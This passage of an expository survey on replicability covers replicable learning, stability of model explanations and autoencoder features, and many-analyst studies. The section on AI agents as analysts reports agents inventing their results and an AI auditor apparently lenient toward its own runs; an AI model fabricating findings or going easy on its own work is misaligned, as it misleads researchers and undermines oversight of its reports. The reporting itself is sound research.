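Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, therefore studied three weaker requirements:

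- *Pointwise*: for any given case, the two classifiers make the same prediction with probability at least 1 − ρ.
- *Approximate*: the two classifiers usually agree on most cases.
- *Semi-replicable*: the classifiers must be identical, but the teams may also share some unlabelled data.

All three still need shared bits, but they make replicable learning possible for every task that is learnable in the ordinary sense, including the blood-pressure cutoff. The pointwise version is close to what a patient would want. In the earlier hospital example, retraining changed the prediction for about 10% of patients. Pointwise replicability with ρ = 0.01 would limit the chance of a change to 1% for each patient. But Hopkins and colleagues' method trains the ordinary classifier about 1/ρ² times on fresh data, which would take about 10,000 training sets here, and they proved that no method can do much better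 for complex classifiers.

### The link with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn about one person from an algorithm's output. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record, and any set O of outputs,

probability that A(S) is in O ≤ e^ε × (probability that A(S′) is in O) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one person's record can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.105. Like uniform stability, differential privacy must hold for every possible dataset. Replicability must hold only for samples from the same source, but it requires the output to stay the same when every record changes.

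Despite these differences, *Stability is Stable* shows how to convert between replicable and private algorithms. The conversion to a private algorithm runs the replicable one on many separate samples with the same random bits. Nearly all the runs return the same output, and each person's data affects only one run, so a private voting procedure can release the most common output. This takes about log(1/δ)/ε runs, or roughly 140 for ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million.

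The other direction uses *correlated sampling*. A sufficiently private algorithm, run on a large enough sample, gives each output nearly the same probability whichever sample it receives. The two teams then need to coordinate their draws from two slightly different distributions. They use the shared bits to generate a sequence of pairs, each containing a random output and a random height between 0 and 1. Each team accepts the first output whose height is below the probability its own distribution gives that output. The teams choose differently only if a height falls between their two probabilities for the output paired with it.

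If the number of possible outputs is finite, this conversion turns a private algorithm that needs n samples into a replicable one that needs about n². Squaring the sample size is unavoidable in general. Estimating d proportions at once takes about log d samples with no extra requirement, √d with privacy and d with replicability. For d = 10,000, these are about 9, 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

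Correlated sampling can also be very slow, because with many possible outputs the teams reject almost every proposal. *Stability is Stable* shows that for some tasks no fast replacement exists, assuming the security of certain encryption schemes in which anyone can turn an encrypted bit into a fresh random encryption of the same bit. The data are many encryptions of one hidden bit, and the task is to output any encryption of it. A private algorithm can pick one at random and re-encrypt it. With its random bits fixed, a replicable algorithm would have to return the same encryption for nearly every sample, so there would be one standard encryption of 0 and one of 1. If the algorithm were fast, an attacker could use it to break the encryption by finding both standard encryptions with the public key, making many fresh encryptions from an intercepted message, and running the algorithm on them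 to see which standard encryption it returns.

### Using the same data repeatedly

Analysts often look at one result before deciding what to test next on the same data. This invalidates ordinary guarantees, because the choice of the second test depends on chance features of the sample. A replicable first analysis largely avoids the problem because, once its random bits are fixed, it returns the same output for nearly every sample. The output therefore carries almost no information about the analyst's particular sample.

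The failure probabilities add up, however. Twenty analyses with ρ = 1% can have a combined ρ of up to 20%. Bringing the total back to 1% requires ρ = 0.05% for each, which takes about 400 times as much data if the data needed grows with 1/ρ². *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the analyst fixes all k analyses in advance, about k times the data for one analysis is enough, or 20 times here, because the algorithms can coordinate so that their mismatches tend to happen together. If the analyst chooses each analysis after seeing the previous results, the data needed does grow with k².

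With differential privacy, the amount of data needed for k analyses grows only with √k, so 20 analyses need about 4.5 times as much data as one, even when the analyst chooses them one by one. Differential privacy also protects against overfitting from reusing data, so someone who only needs valid conclusions can use it and collect less data. The extra data for replicability are worth collecting only if other teams have to get identical results.

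### Experiments so far

*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gives the first fast replicable algorithm for learning *parities* from any source of data. In this task, each case has several yes-or-no features, and its label shows whether a hidden subset of those features has an odd number of "yes" answers. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, solves a system of equations to find a subset that fits all the training data. It is unstable when some features are rare, because a rare feature may appear in one sample but not in the next.

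The experiment compared both methods on 20 features, some of them very rare, using 100 pairs of independent samples at each sample size. Gaussian elimination returned identical answers in only 20% to 30% of pairs, but its accuracy was nearly 100%. The replicable algorithm returned identical answers in about 90% of pairs at the larger sample sizes, with an accuracy of about 88% at 1,000 examples. It agrees more often because it leaves out directions in the data that too few examples support, which lowers its accuracy. The proof's guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with d⁶/(ρ²ε²), which is more than a trillion for 20 features, a ρ of 0.05 and an error rate of 12%. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the 90% agreement, which was observed on one data source.

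Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, fit a ridge regression and round its coefficients to a shared random grid. In their reinforcement learning experiments, this produced identical or more consistent behaviour with far fewer samples than the theory requires. They also used the idea to make neural networks behave more consistently. This is a more realistic aim than identical networks, because if each of a million weights had its own grid, at least one weight would almost certainly differ on a new sample.

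Replicable algorithms are therefore practical today mainly when the output has few parts and data is plentiful, as with survey shares or short lists of common mutations. Even then, the guarantee requires both teams to sample from the same source. If the true share of "yes" answers is 0.03 higher in the second team's population, the teams' rounded shares will differ at least 15% of the time, no matter how many people they ask.

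## Whether explanations of models are stable

A replicable algorithm comes with a proof that a second team will probably get the same answer. Most methods for explaining trained models have no such proof, so researchers test an explanation by rerunning the method under slightly different conditions. The explanation may change because new training data or a new seed changed the model, or because the explanation method itself makes random choices.

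### Where the randomness enters

*Variable-importance scores* rank a model's inputs by how much the model relies on them. Some, such as the sizes of the Lasso's coefficients, come straight from the fitted model. Others, such as *permutation importance*, need a second step. Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values across the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. The random shuffle affects the scores, but the training data usually affect them more, because the data determine which variables the model uses, such as which of two near-identical genes it picks.

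Other methods explain a single prediction. *LIME* generates random variants of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to these predictions, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. Because the variants are random, two runs can give different explanations for the same patient and the same trained model. Suppose two variables have true local coefficients of 0.30 and 0.28, and with 1,000 variants their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.02. The variable with the smaller true coefficient then ranks higher in about 24% of runs. With 100,000 variants this almost never happens. But the analyst still has to decide how close a variant must be to count, and a different choice can give different coefficients.

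*SHAP* uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It reveals the variables one at a time and credits each with the change in the prediction when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Twenty variables have more than 10¹⁸ orders, so the software often samples some of them. It also has to fill in values for the unrevealed variables, usually from a background dataset. For a linear model, a variable's credit is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. If each year of age adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, a 60-year-old's age gets a credit of +5 points when the background average age is 50, but −2.5 points when it is 65.

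Clusterings and many *low-dimensional maps* depend on the sample and often on a random start. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP draw these maps by reducing many variables to two. A map's coordinates can rotate or flip between runs, so analysts check whether each case keeps the same neighbours.

### Rankings, clusters and maps on 25 datasets

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested these kinds of explanation on 25 benchmark datasets, including frog calls, spam emails and gene activity in tumours. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 100 times and ran the methods on every training set. For clusterings and maps, they also tried adding random noise. The 14 importance methods included coefficients, permutation importance, Shapley values and several techniques for neural networks. To compare two rankings, they calculated the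 share of variables the rankings had in common among the top one, top two and so on, then averaged these shares.

Most rankings were unstable and less stable than the predictions. Part of this gap comes from the measures, because chance agreement is much higher for class labels than for short lists drawn from thousands of variables. In the DNase data, a genomic dataset with more variables than observations, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9 and every other method below 0.3. This high score needs checking before anyone relies on it, because with so many variables, shuffling any one of them may not change a single prediction. If the software then lists tied variables in column order, that order alone will make the rankings agree.

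No method was the most stable on every dataset, and simple models were not reliably more stable than complex ones. Different methods also gave different rankings of the same data. An analyst therefore has to test the candidate methods on each dataset rather than choose a stable one in advance.

Accuracy did not predict stability either. They were significantly related on only two datasets, and on one of these, a version of the vitamin B2 data, the relationship arose because the neural networks did poorly on both. This evidence is limited because the methods were about equally accurate on most datasets, so a relationship would have been hard to detect. Still, a good test score can't replace a stability check, because Gan and colleagues found that methods with similar accuracy differed significantly in stability on five of the classification datasets.

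Clusterings were more stable than importance rankings, but different clustering methods typically agreed only at an adjusted Rand index of about 0.5. Even K-means and K-means++, which differ only in how they pick the starting centres, reached just 0.812. In the TCGA data on 445 breast tumours, clusters drawn on the low-dimensional maps were moderately stable across reruns but matched the five known classes no better than chance (an accuracy of zero). The clusters may reflect something else real, such as which laboratory processed each tumour.

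The stability of the maps depended on what was measured. A deep autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the data, preserved each case's neighbours more consistently than any other method, but clusters drawn on its maps were the least consistent.

The study covers only tabular data, not images, text or time series, and only explanations of whole models. Gan and colleagues added up Shapley values over all training cases, which can hide large changes for single patients. They left out LIME, noting only that earlier work had examined the uncertainty from its sampling. A patient therefore can't learn from the results whether the reasons given for their own prediction would stay the same in a rerun.

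### Features inside neural networks

Explaining the inside of a neural network is harder, because nobody knows beforehand what the variables are. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, h. A single number on this list often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites h as a combination of a few *features* from a much longer list:

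z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The *encoder* (first line) computes how active each feature is, and σ sets most of these activities to zero. The *decoder* (second line) rebuilds the original numbers from the active features. Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², with either the Lasso's penalty on z or a rule that keeps only the k most active features (a *TopK* autoencoder). Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "adverbs of frequency".

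Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The features have no fixed order, so the researchers had to match them:

1. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.
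2. An algorithm pairs each feature in one run with exactly one feature in the other, making the average cosine as high as possible. It does this once for the encoder and once for the decoder.
3. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

Such a match is very unlikely to arise by chance. In a space with 768 dimensions, the size of a small language model's activations, the closest of 32,000 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

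Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

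*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds in a clinical model with 14.5 million parameters, and suggests the model's small size as one likely reason. That explanation fits poorly with Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller models tend to share more features.

Overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder, and Paulo and Belrose found more of it with the Lasso's penalty than with TopK. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured what autoencoders lose in exchange for this stability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For each feature, they counted how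 many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares their main setting, TopK with 64 active features, with other types trained on the same layer.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
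|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned cutoff for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The Lasso penalty gives the most stable features but the least accurate reconstruction. In the main setting, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The shorter list of features and the looser matching rule, which ignores the encoder, probably both contribute to the difference.

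Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ranked the types in the opposite order. On Pythia 160M, TopK autoencoders were among the most consistent, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features, and those with the Lasso penalty did worse. But the researchers had tuned each type's settings to maximize this score. The score also averages over all features, and rarely active features were the least consistent, which lowers the score of a type with many of them, as the Lasso version had. Matched TopK features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times.

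An autoencoder can also reconstruct its inputs well long before its features become stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one setting only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Even very long training doesn't make every feature stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

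### Different features in the same subspace

If a feature doesn't reappear in a new run, the run may have missed something or represented the same thing differently. Suppose one person gives positions on a map as distances north and east, and another as distances north-east and north-west. Both pairs of directions describe the same plane, but comparing the directions one by one would find no matches.

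Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability is of this kind. By a measure called effective rank, the decoder directions of unstable features fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. The main dimensions from one run also captured the unstable features of another run well. But 450 dimensions picked at random capture, on average, 59% of the variance of any set of directions, so only overlap beyond that is evidence of shared structure.

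Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the mechanism could produce unstable features by making artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in almost every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although different runs agreed on the plane itself more than chance would predict. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

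Spare capacity is another cause of instability. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80 true ones. The best match for each true feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so every run found nearly all the true features. Between runs, the average similarity was only 0.77, but this average includes the 80 surplus features, which can duplicate the true ones in many equally good ways.

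Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features in GPT-2 did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features' labels more often referred to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Unstable features are therefore acceptable to someone who only wants to reconstruct a model's activity, but they are a problem for anyone who hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders usefully divide up a model's activity but don't provide a complete list of the features it truly uses. Readable labels don't show which features are real, either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing,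 the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic labels could still score highly.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Some researchers study how a model carries out a task, not just what it represents, by looking for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. In a common test task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. A typical method replaces each connection's value separately with its value from an altered prompt and scores the connection by how much the output changes. It then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

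Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this procedure on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, for three models and three tasks. On average, two circuits for the same model and task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.561. Changing the method's settings affected the circuits even more. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, six configurations gave circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. These circuits all disagreed with the full model on 19% to 20% of prompts, so an analyst could not have used this rate, the usual measure of quality, to choose which one to report.

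Rewording the prompts had a smaller effect in this study, with an average overlap of 0.799. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much larger effect when they looked for a separate circuit for each prompt. When GPT-2 had to make a verb agree with its subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues did not reword the prompts for this task, and they averaged over many prompts before selecting a circuit. Averaging can hide differences between templates and may produce a mixed circuit that the model doesn't use for any one sentence.

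Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to continue a repeated sequence of words, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core that most word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected the difference in small networks known to use two separate mechanisms. Comparing connections was therefore the wrong way to tell whether the mechanism had changed in these models.

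Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, went further and deliberately searched for alternatives. After finding one circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits solved the task perfectly. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Ordinary reruns would rarely produce two circuits this different, but the search shows that a core that keeps reappearing across reruns need not be the only one that works.

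### Making explanations more consistent

Several groups want researchers to report how stable their explanations are. Song and colleagues propose a consistency score for every autoencoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice and adds that few comparisons of autoencoder types check whether the differences between types exceed those between seeds. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples, though their own average was 0.561.

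Researchers can also make explanations more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with those that recurred most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, but the method requires training several autoencoders first. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the weights. Such a penalty provably guarantees stability in regression, but the proof requires a convex loss, which autoencoders don't have.

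Wu and colleagues developed a scoring method that gave equal or higher overlap between the circuits found from different samples of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs, which amounts to stability selection. Neither approach helps if the model actually uses different circuits for different sentences.

### Stable explanations that are wrong

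An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reaches its output. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose LIME is used to explain a model whose predicted risk rises with the square of the distance from normal blood pressure, and a patient's pressure is exactly normal. Variants above and below normal raise the risk equally, so the best straight line through them is flat. With enough variants, every run gives a coefficient close to zero, and the doctor concludes that the model ignores blood pressure. Allen and colleagues warn that LIME is misleading whenever its simple model fails to capture the original one.

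One check for faithfulness even requires the explanation to change. Gan and colleagues cite a test for *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a prediction. The test replaces the model's weights with random ones or shuffles the training labels. If the map stays much the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned.

Conversely, unstable explanations can be faithful. If retraining makes the Lasso switch from one gene to another with nearly identical values, each list of coefficients still correctly describes its own model. Averaging the two lists would give a more stable result that describes neither model.

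For features inside a network, Barez and colleagues recommend three experiments on the model itself. Switching off the feature should remove the behaviour it supposedly explains (necessity), switching on that feature alone should produce it (sufficiency), and the effect should be limited to the concept in the feature's label (specificity).

The first two tests also apply to circuits, but passing them doesn't show that an explanation is unique. Chen and colleagues' two circuits, A and B, each solve the task alone, so each is sufficient. Removing A's connections while keeping all the others lowers accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Removing B's connections has the same effect, so both circuits also appear necessary. Yet B solves the task without 92% of A's connections. Accuracy presumably falls when A is removed because the leftover connections interfere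 with B. A researcher who had found only A could have run both tests and wrongly concluded that it was the only mechanism.

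## Testing the analyst's own choices

All the checks so far start from a finished dataset. Before running the Lasso or training a network, an analyst has to decide how to handle missing values, how to measure the outcome and which kind of model to fit. Another competent analyst might choose differently and reach a different conclusion.

Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, describe a graduate statistics course in which students worked with records of children who had come to emergency departments with head injuries. The aim was to identify children who could safely go without a CT scan. Many entries were missing or inconsistent. The code 92 meant that a question did not apply to the child, while a blank could mean that busy staff had skipped it. The students had guidance from a clinician but still handled such entries very differently. Model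 performance varied about as much between the resulting datasets as between bootstrap samples of one student's dataset.

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling variation, the kind the bootstrap measures, because its formula takes the cleaned data and the model as given. Suppose that analysts' choices scatter the estimates around the truth as widely as sampling does, and that the two sources are independent. The total spread is then √2 times the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time. Collecting more data can lower that percentage further, because it shrinks the standard error but not necessarily the differences between analysts.

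How an analyst defines a variable can reverse a result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents (language models that write and run their own code) study trading in a large US share fund from 2015 to 2024. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be right because the share price rose over the period. The choice of model family can also change the result. If very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, a straight-line model may show no effect, whereas a decision tree can detect both dangers.

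### Running every reasonable analysis

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Steegen and colleagues proposed *multiverse analysis*, in which analysts list the reasonable options for each decision, run every combination and report all the results. Five decisions with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 analyses. A *specification curve* plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see which decisions affect the result.

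*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) objects that many such collections mix good options with bad ones. Options belong together only if they are equally good ways of answering the same question, or if nobody knows which is better. An inferior option adds results that can hide a real effect or make a sound finding look fragile. Dollar volume and share volume, for instance, answer different questions, so the range from −4.6% to 6.1% doesn't measure uncertainty about either.

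One reply is to screen the options before running any analysis. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published papers, mostly on information systems and finance. One AI agent listed 1,857 options, and another graded them before any estimates existed, rating 952 as valid, 624 as questionable and 281 as invalid. The screening recorded the reasons for the grades, but much of the disagreement over which options to use became disagreement over how to grade them. In three of the ten papers, the grading agent rejected the option behind the published headline result.

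### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers can give the same data to independent analysts and see what they choose, instead of listing the options themselves. In a 2018 study, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. But researchers may have picked the questions for such studies because analysts were likely to disagree about them.

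Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, therefore drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. From each study they took one claim that an effect exists in a particular direction. They gave the claim and the original data to at least five analysts, who each chose their own method and reported a single main result. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. The table gives effect sizes as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' means in standard deviations.

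| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Reanalysis effects within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Reanalysis effects within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Claims that every analyst upheld | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the analysts upheld | 80% |

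If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five analysts would uphold about 22% of the claims. They actually upheld 34% unanimously, which suggests that some claims are considerably more robust than others. Analysts unanimously upheld nearly half of the claims from experiments but less than a third of those from observational data, where there are usually more decisions to make. Agreement was not visibly more common with larger samples or among analysts who rated their own expertise higher.

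The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Aczel and colleagues can't tell whether the original authors leaned towards larger effects or the reanalysts towards smaller ones.

The share of unanimous claims depends on the number of analysts, since each additional analyst might disagree. The sample also leaves out studies whose data were unavailable or whose published results the team could not reproduce, and those studies may well be less robust. Poor reanalyses could account for some of the disagreement, but among those that other researchers graded, high-quality reanalyses agreed with the original no more often than medium-quality ones.

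Such projects are expensive. Gao and Xiao cite one in finance that occupied 343 researchers for the equivalent of 27 years of work.

### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can do the same job for far less money. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents each tested six hypotheses about the share fund, revised their work after written reviews by other agents, and revised it again after seeing the five top-rated reports. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

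The reviews barely changed the spread of estimates, although 42% of the agents switched to a different measure. After agents saw the top-rated reports, estimates based on the same kind of measure moved much closer together, but mostly because the agents copied. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between analysts who have seen each other's work is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

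AI agents also make it easier to game the results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the one on red cards. They fixed the data, the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and varied only the language model and the instructions. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Other instructions told the agent to look for supporting results, and the strongest version openly encouraged it to try analyses until one supported the hypothesis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with that version than with the most sceptical instructions, depending on the dataset.

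An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them, for example because the agent had invented its results. It rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions pushed hardest for a particular answer and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results between instructions but did not close it, so someone who wants a particular answer can find an analysis that supports it and passes review. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the four models tested. It rejected fewer of its own runs than of any other model's, perhaps because they were better or because it was lenient towards its own work.

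Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact instructions and the whole distribution of results. Gao and Xiao's separation of roles also helps, because the agent grading the options isn't told which ones favour the hypothesis. Neither measure stops an author from repeating the whole procedure and publishing the most convenient version. A journal could prevent that by running the procedure itself.

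This would be affordable, since Gao and Xiao's agents ran 1,755 analyses for the ten published papers at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper. Depending on the paper, 22% to 100% of the analyses gave an effect in the published direction, and 0% to 78% gave one that was also statistically significant. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. The ten papers are not a random sample, so these figures don't estimate how robust the journal's papers are in general.

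A finding that holds up in many analyses isn't necessarily correct, either. For another of the papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but only one of those 91 also passed a placebo test, which checks for the effect where there should be none.

The agents cost little to run, but they used a narrower range of methods than human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the share-fund data, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier finance project had worked with relative changes. The instructions may have nudged the agents towards trend lines. A fixed list of options can also be too narrow. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into such a list, about a third of the 1,120 decisions did not fit. One of the unlisted decisions changed a conclusion.

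### PCS inference in four steps

A multiverse analysis varies the analyst's choices, and the bootstrap varies the sample. Yu and Kumbier's *PCS framework* combines the two. The letters stand for predictability, computability and stability. A model must predict well before anyone interprets it, the computation must be feasible, and the result must hold up under reasonable changes at every stage, from the wording of the question to the final interpretation. Yu and Kumbier turn this into a procedure called *PCS inference*:

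1. **Formulate the problem and the perturbations.** Translate the question into a stability target, such as a predicted risk. Choose the cleaning rules, models and resampling scheme to vary, and write down why each is appropriate.
2. **Screen out poor predictors.** Measure each model's prediction error on data it did not train on, and keep only the models with an error below a threshold τ:

   Λ* = {λ ∈ Λ : prediction error of λ < τ}

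3. **Compute the target for all surviving combinations.** Run every remaining model on every perturbed dataset.
4. **Report a perturbation interval.** Summarize the results by their range, for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

*Prediction screening* excludes models that predict badly, because such a model has probably failed to capture the process under study, and its disagreement with better models is weak evidence about it. The analyst could apply an accepted standard in the field, keep a fixed number of top models, or keep every model within a set distance of the best one. If the final aim is prediction, the analyst should screen by cross-validation and save the test data for the end.

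The framework also requires *PCS documentation*, a notebook that combines code with written explanations of the question and of how the data were collected, cleaned, explored, modelled and interpreted. Yu and Kumbier use it to answer the charge that the choice of perturbations is subjective. Rewolinski and Yu also advise keeping several cleaned versions of the data from the start, so that later steps can use all of them.

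### An invented example

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate one patient's risk of relapse. Many of its patient records lack a weight, and the analysts could leave those patients out, fill in the average weight, or predict the weight from other variables. They could also use either a regression or a single decision tree. They train every combination on 100 bootstrap samples, which gives 3 × 2 × 100 = 600 estimates of the risk. All the numbers are invented, and the 100 estimates in each row are spread evenly over the range shown.

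| Missing weights | Model | Wrong predictions on held-out patients | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave patients out | Regression | 20% | 18–22% |
| Fill in the average | Regression | 21% | 20–24% |
| Predict the weight | Regression | 20% | 22–26% |
| Leave patients out | Tree | 29% | 28–38% |
| Fill in the average | Tree | 31% | 30–40% |
| Predict the weight | Tree | 30% | 32–42% |

The analysts decided beforehand to drop any combination whose error rate was more than five percentage points above the lowest. This removed all three trees and left 300 estimates. The next table gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile for different sets of results.

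| Results included | Estimates | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, patients left out | 100 | 18.4–21.6% |
| Regression, weight predicted | 100 | 22.4–25.6% |
| All six combinations | 600 | 20.2–38.0% |
| The three that passed screening | 300 | 19.2–24.8% |

Two analysts who both used regression but treated missing weights differently would report intervals that don't overlap. The interval after screening includes most of both. Without screening, the trees would have made that interval more than three times as wide.

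How well screening works depends on the threshold. If the analysts had allowed a difference of 12 points, all the trees would have passed, so they should fix the threshold before they see the risk estimates. Screening also can't show which treatment of missing weights is best here, because the three regressions predict about equally well.

### What a perturbation interval means

The interval from 19.2% to 24.8% contains the middle 80% of the estimates that passed screening, but it does not have an 80% chance of containing the patient's true risk. If the analysts had used one method and varied only the bootstrap sample, the result would have been an ordinary bootstrap confidence interval, and they could have used statistical theory to work out how often such intervals contain the true value. But the analysts chose the three cleaning rules themselves, rather than drawing them at random from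 a population of rules, and gave them equal weight. Nobody knows how often a range built this way contains the true value. All three rules could also be wrong in the same direction, for instance if staff mostly failed to weigh the sickest patients.

The variants are not independent evidence either, because they all use the same patients. Suppose the analysts added seven near-copies of the second rule, such as filling in the median weight or rounding the average. They would have 1,000 regression estimates, and the interval would shrink to 20.2–23.8% with no new patients. Near-copies also occur in practice. For one of Gao and Xiao's papers, 216 analyses produced only 191 different estimates.

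Gao and Xiao accept that the share of supportive analyses is a description and not a probability. An analyst who wants a significance test can run a permutation test on the whole set of analyses. The analyst reshuffles the data to remove any real effect, reruns all the analyses, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone produces an equally strong set of results. Near-copies don't invalidate the test because they are also in every reshuffled set. For the paper with 216 analyses, only 30% were individually significant in the published direction, but the set as a whole was significant (p = 0.035).

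The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten decisions with three options each give 59,049 analyses, or 5.9 million if each is run on 100 bootstrap samples. Gao and Xiao kept the number down by crossing only the four to eight most consequential decisions in each paper and fixing most of the others at a default. This is sensible, but it requires someone to judge which decisions are consequential before seeing the results.

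### Calibrated intervals for predictions

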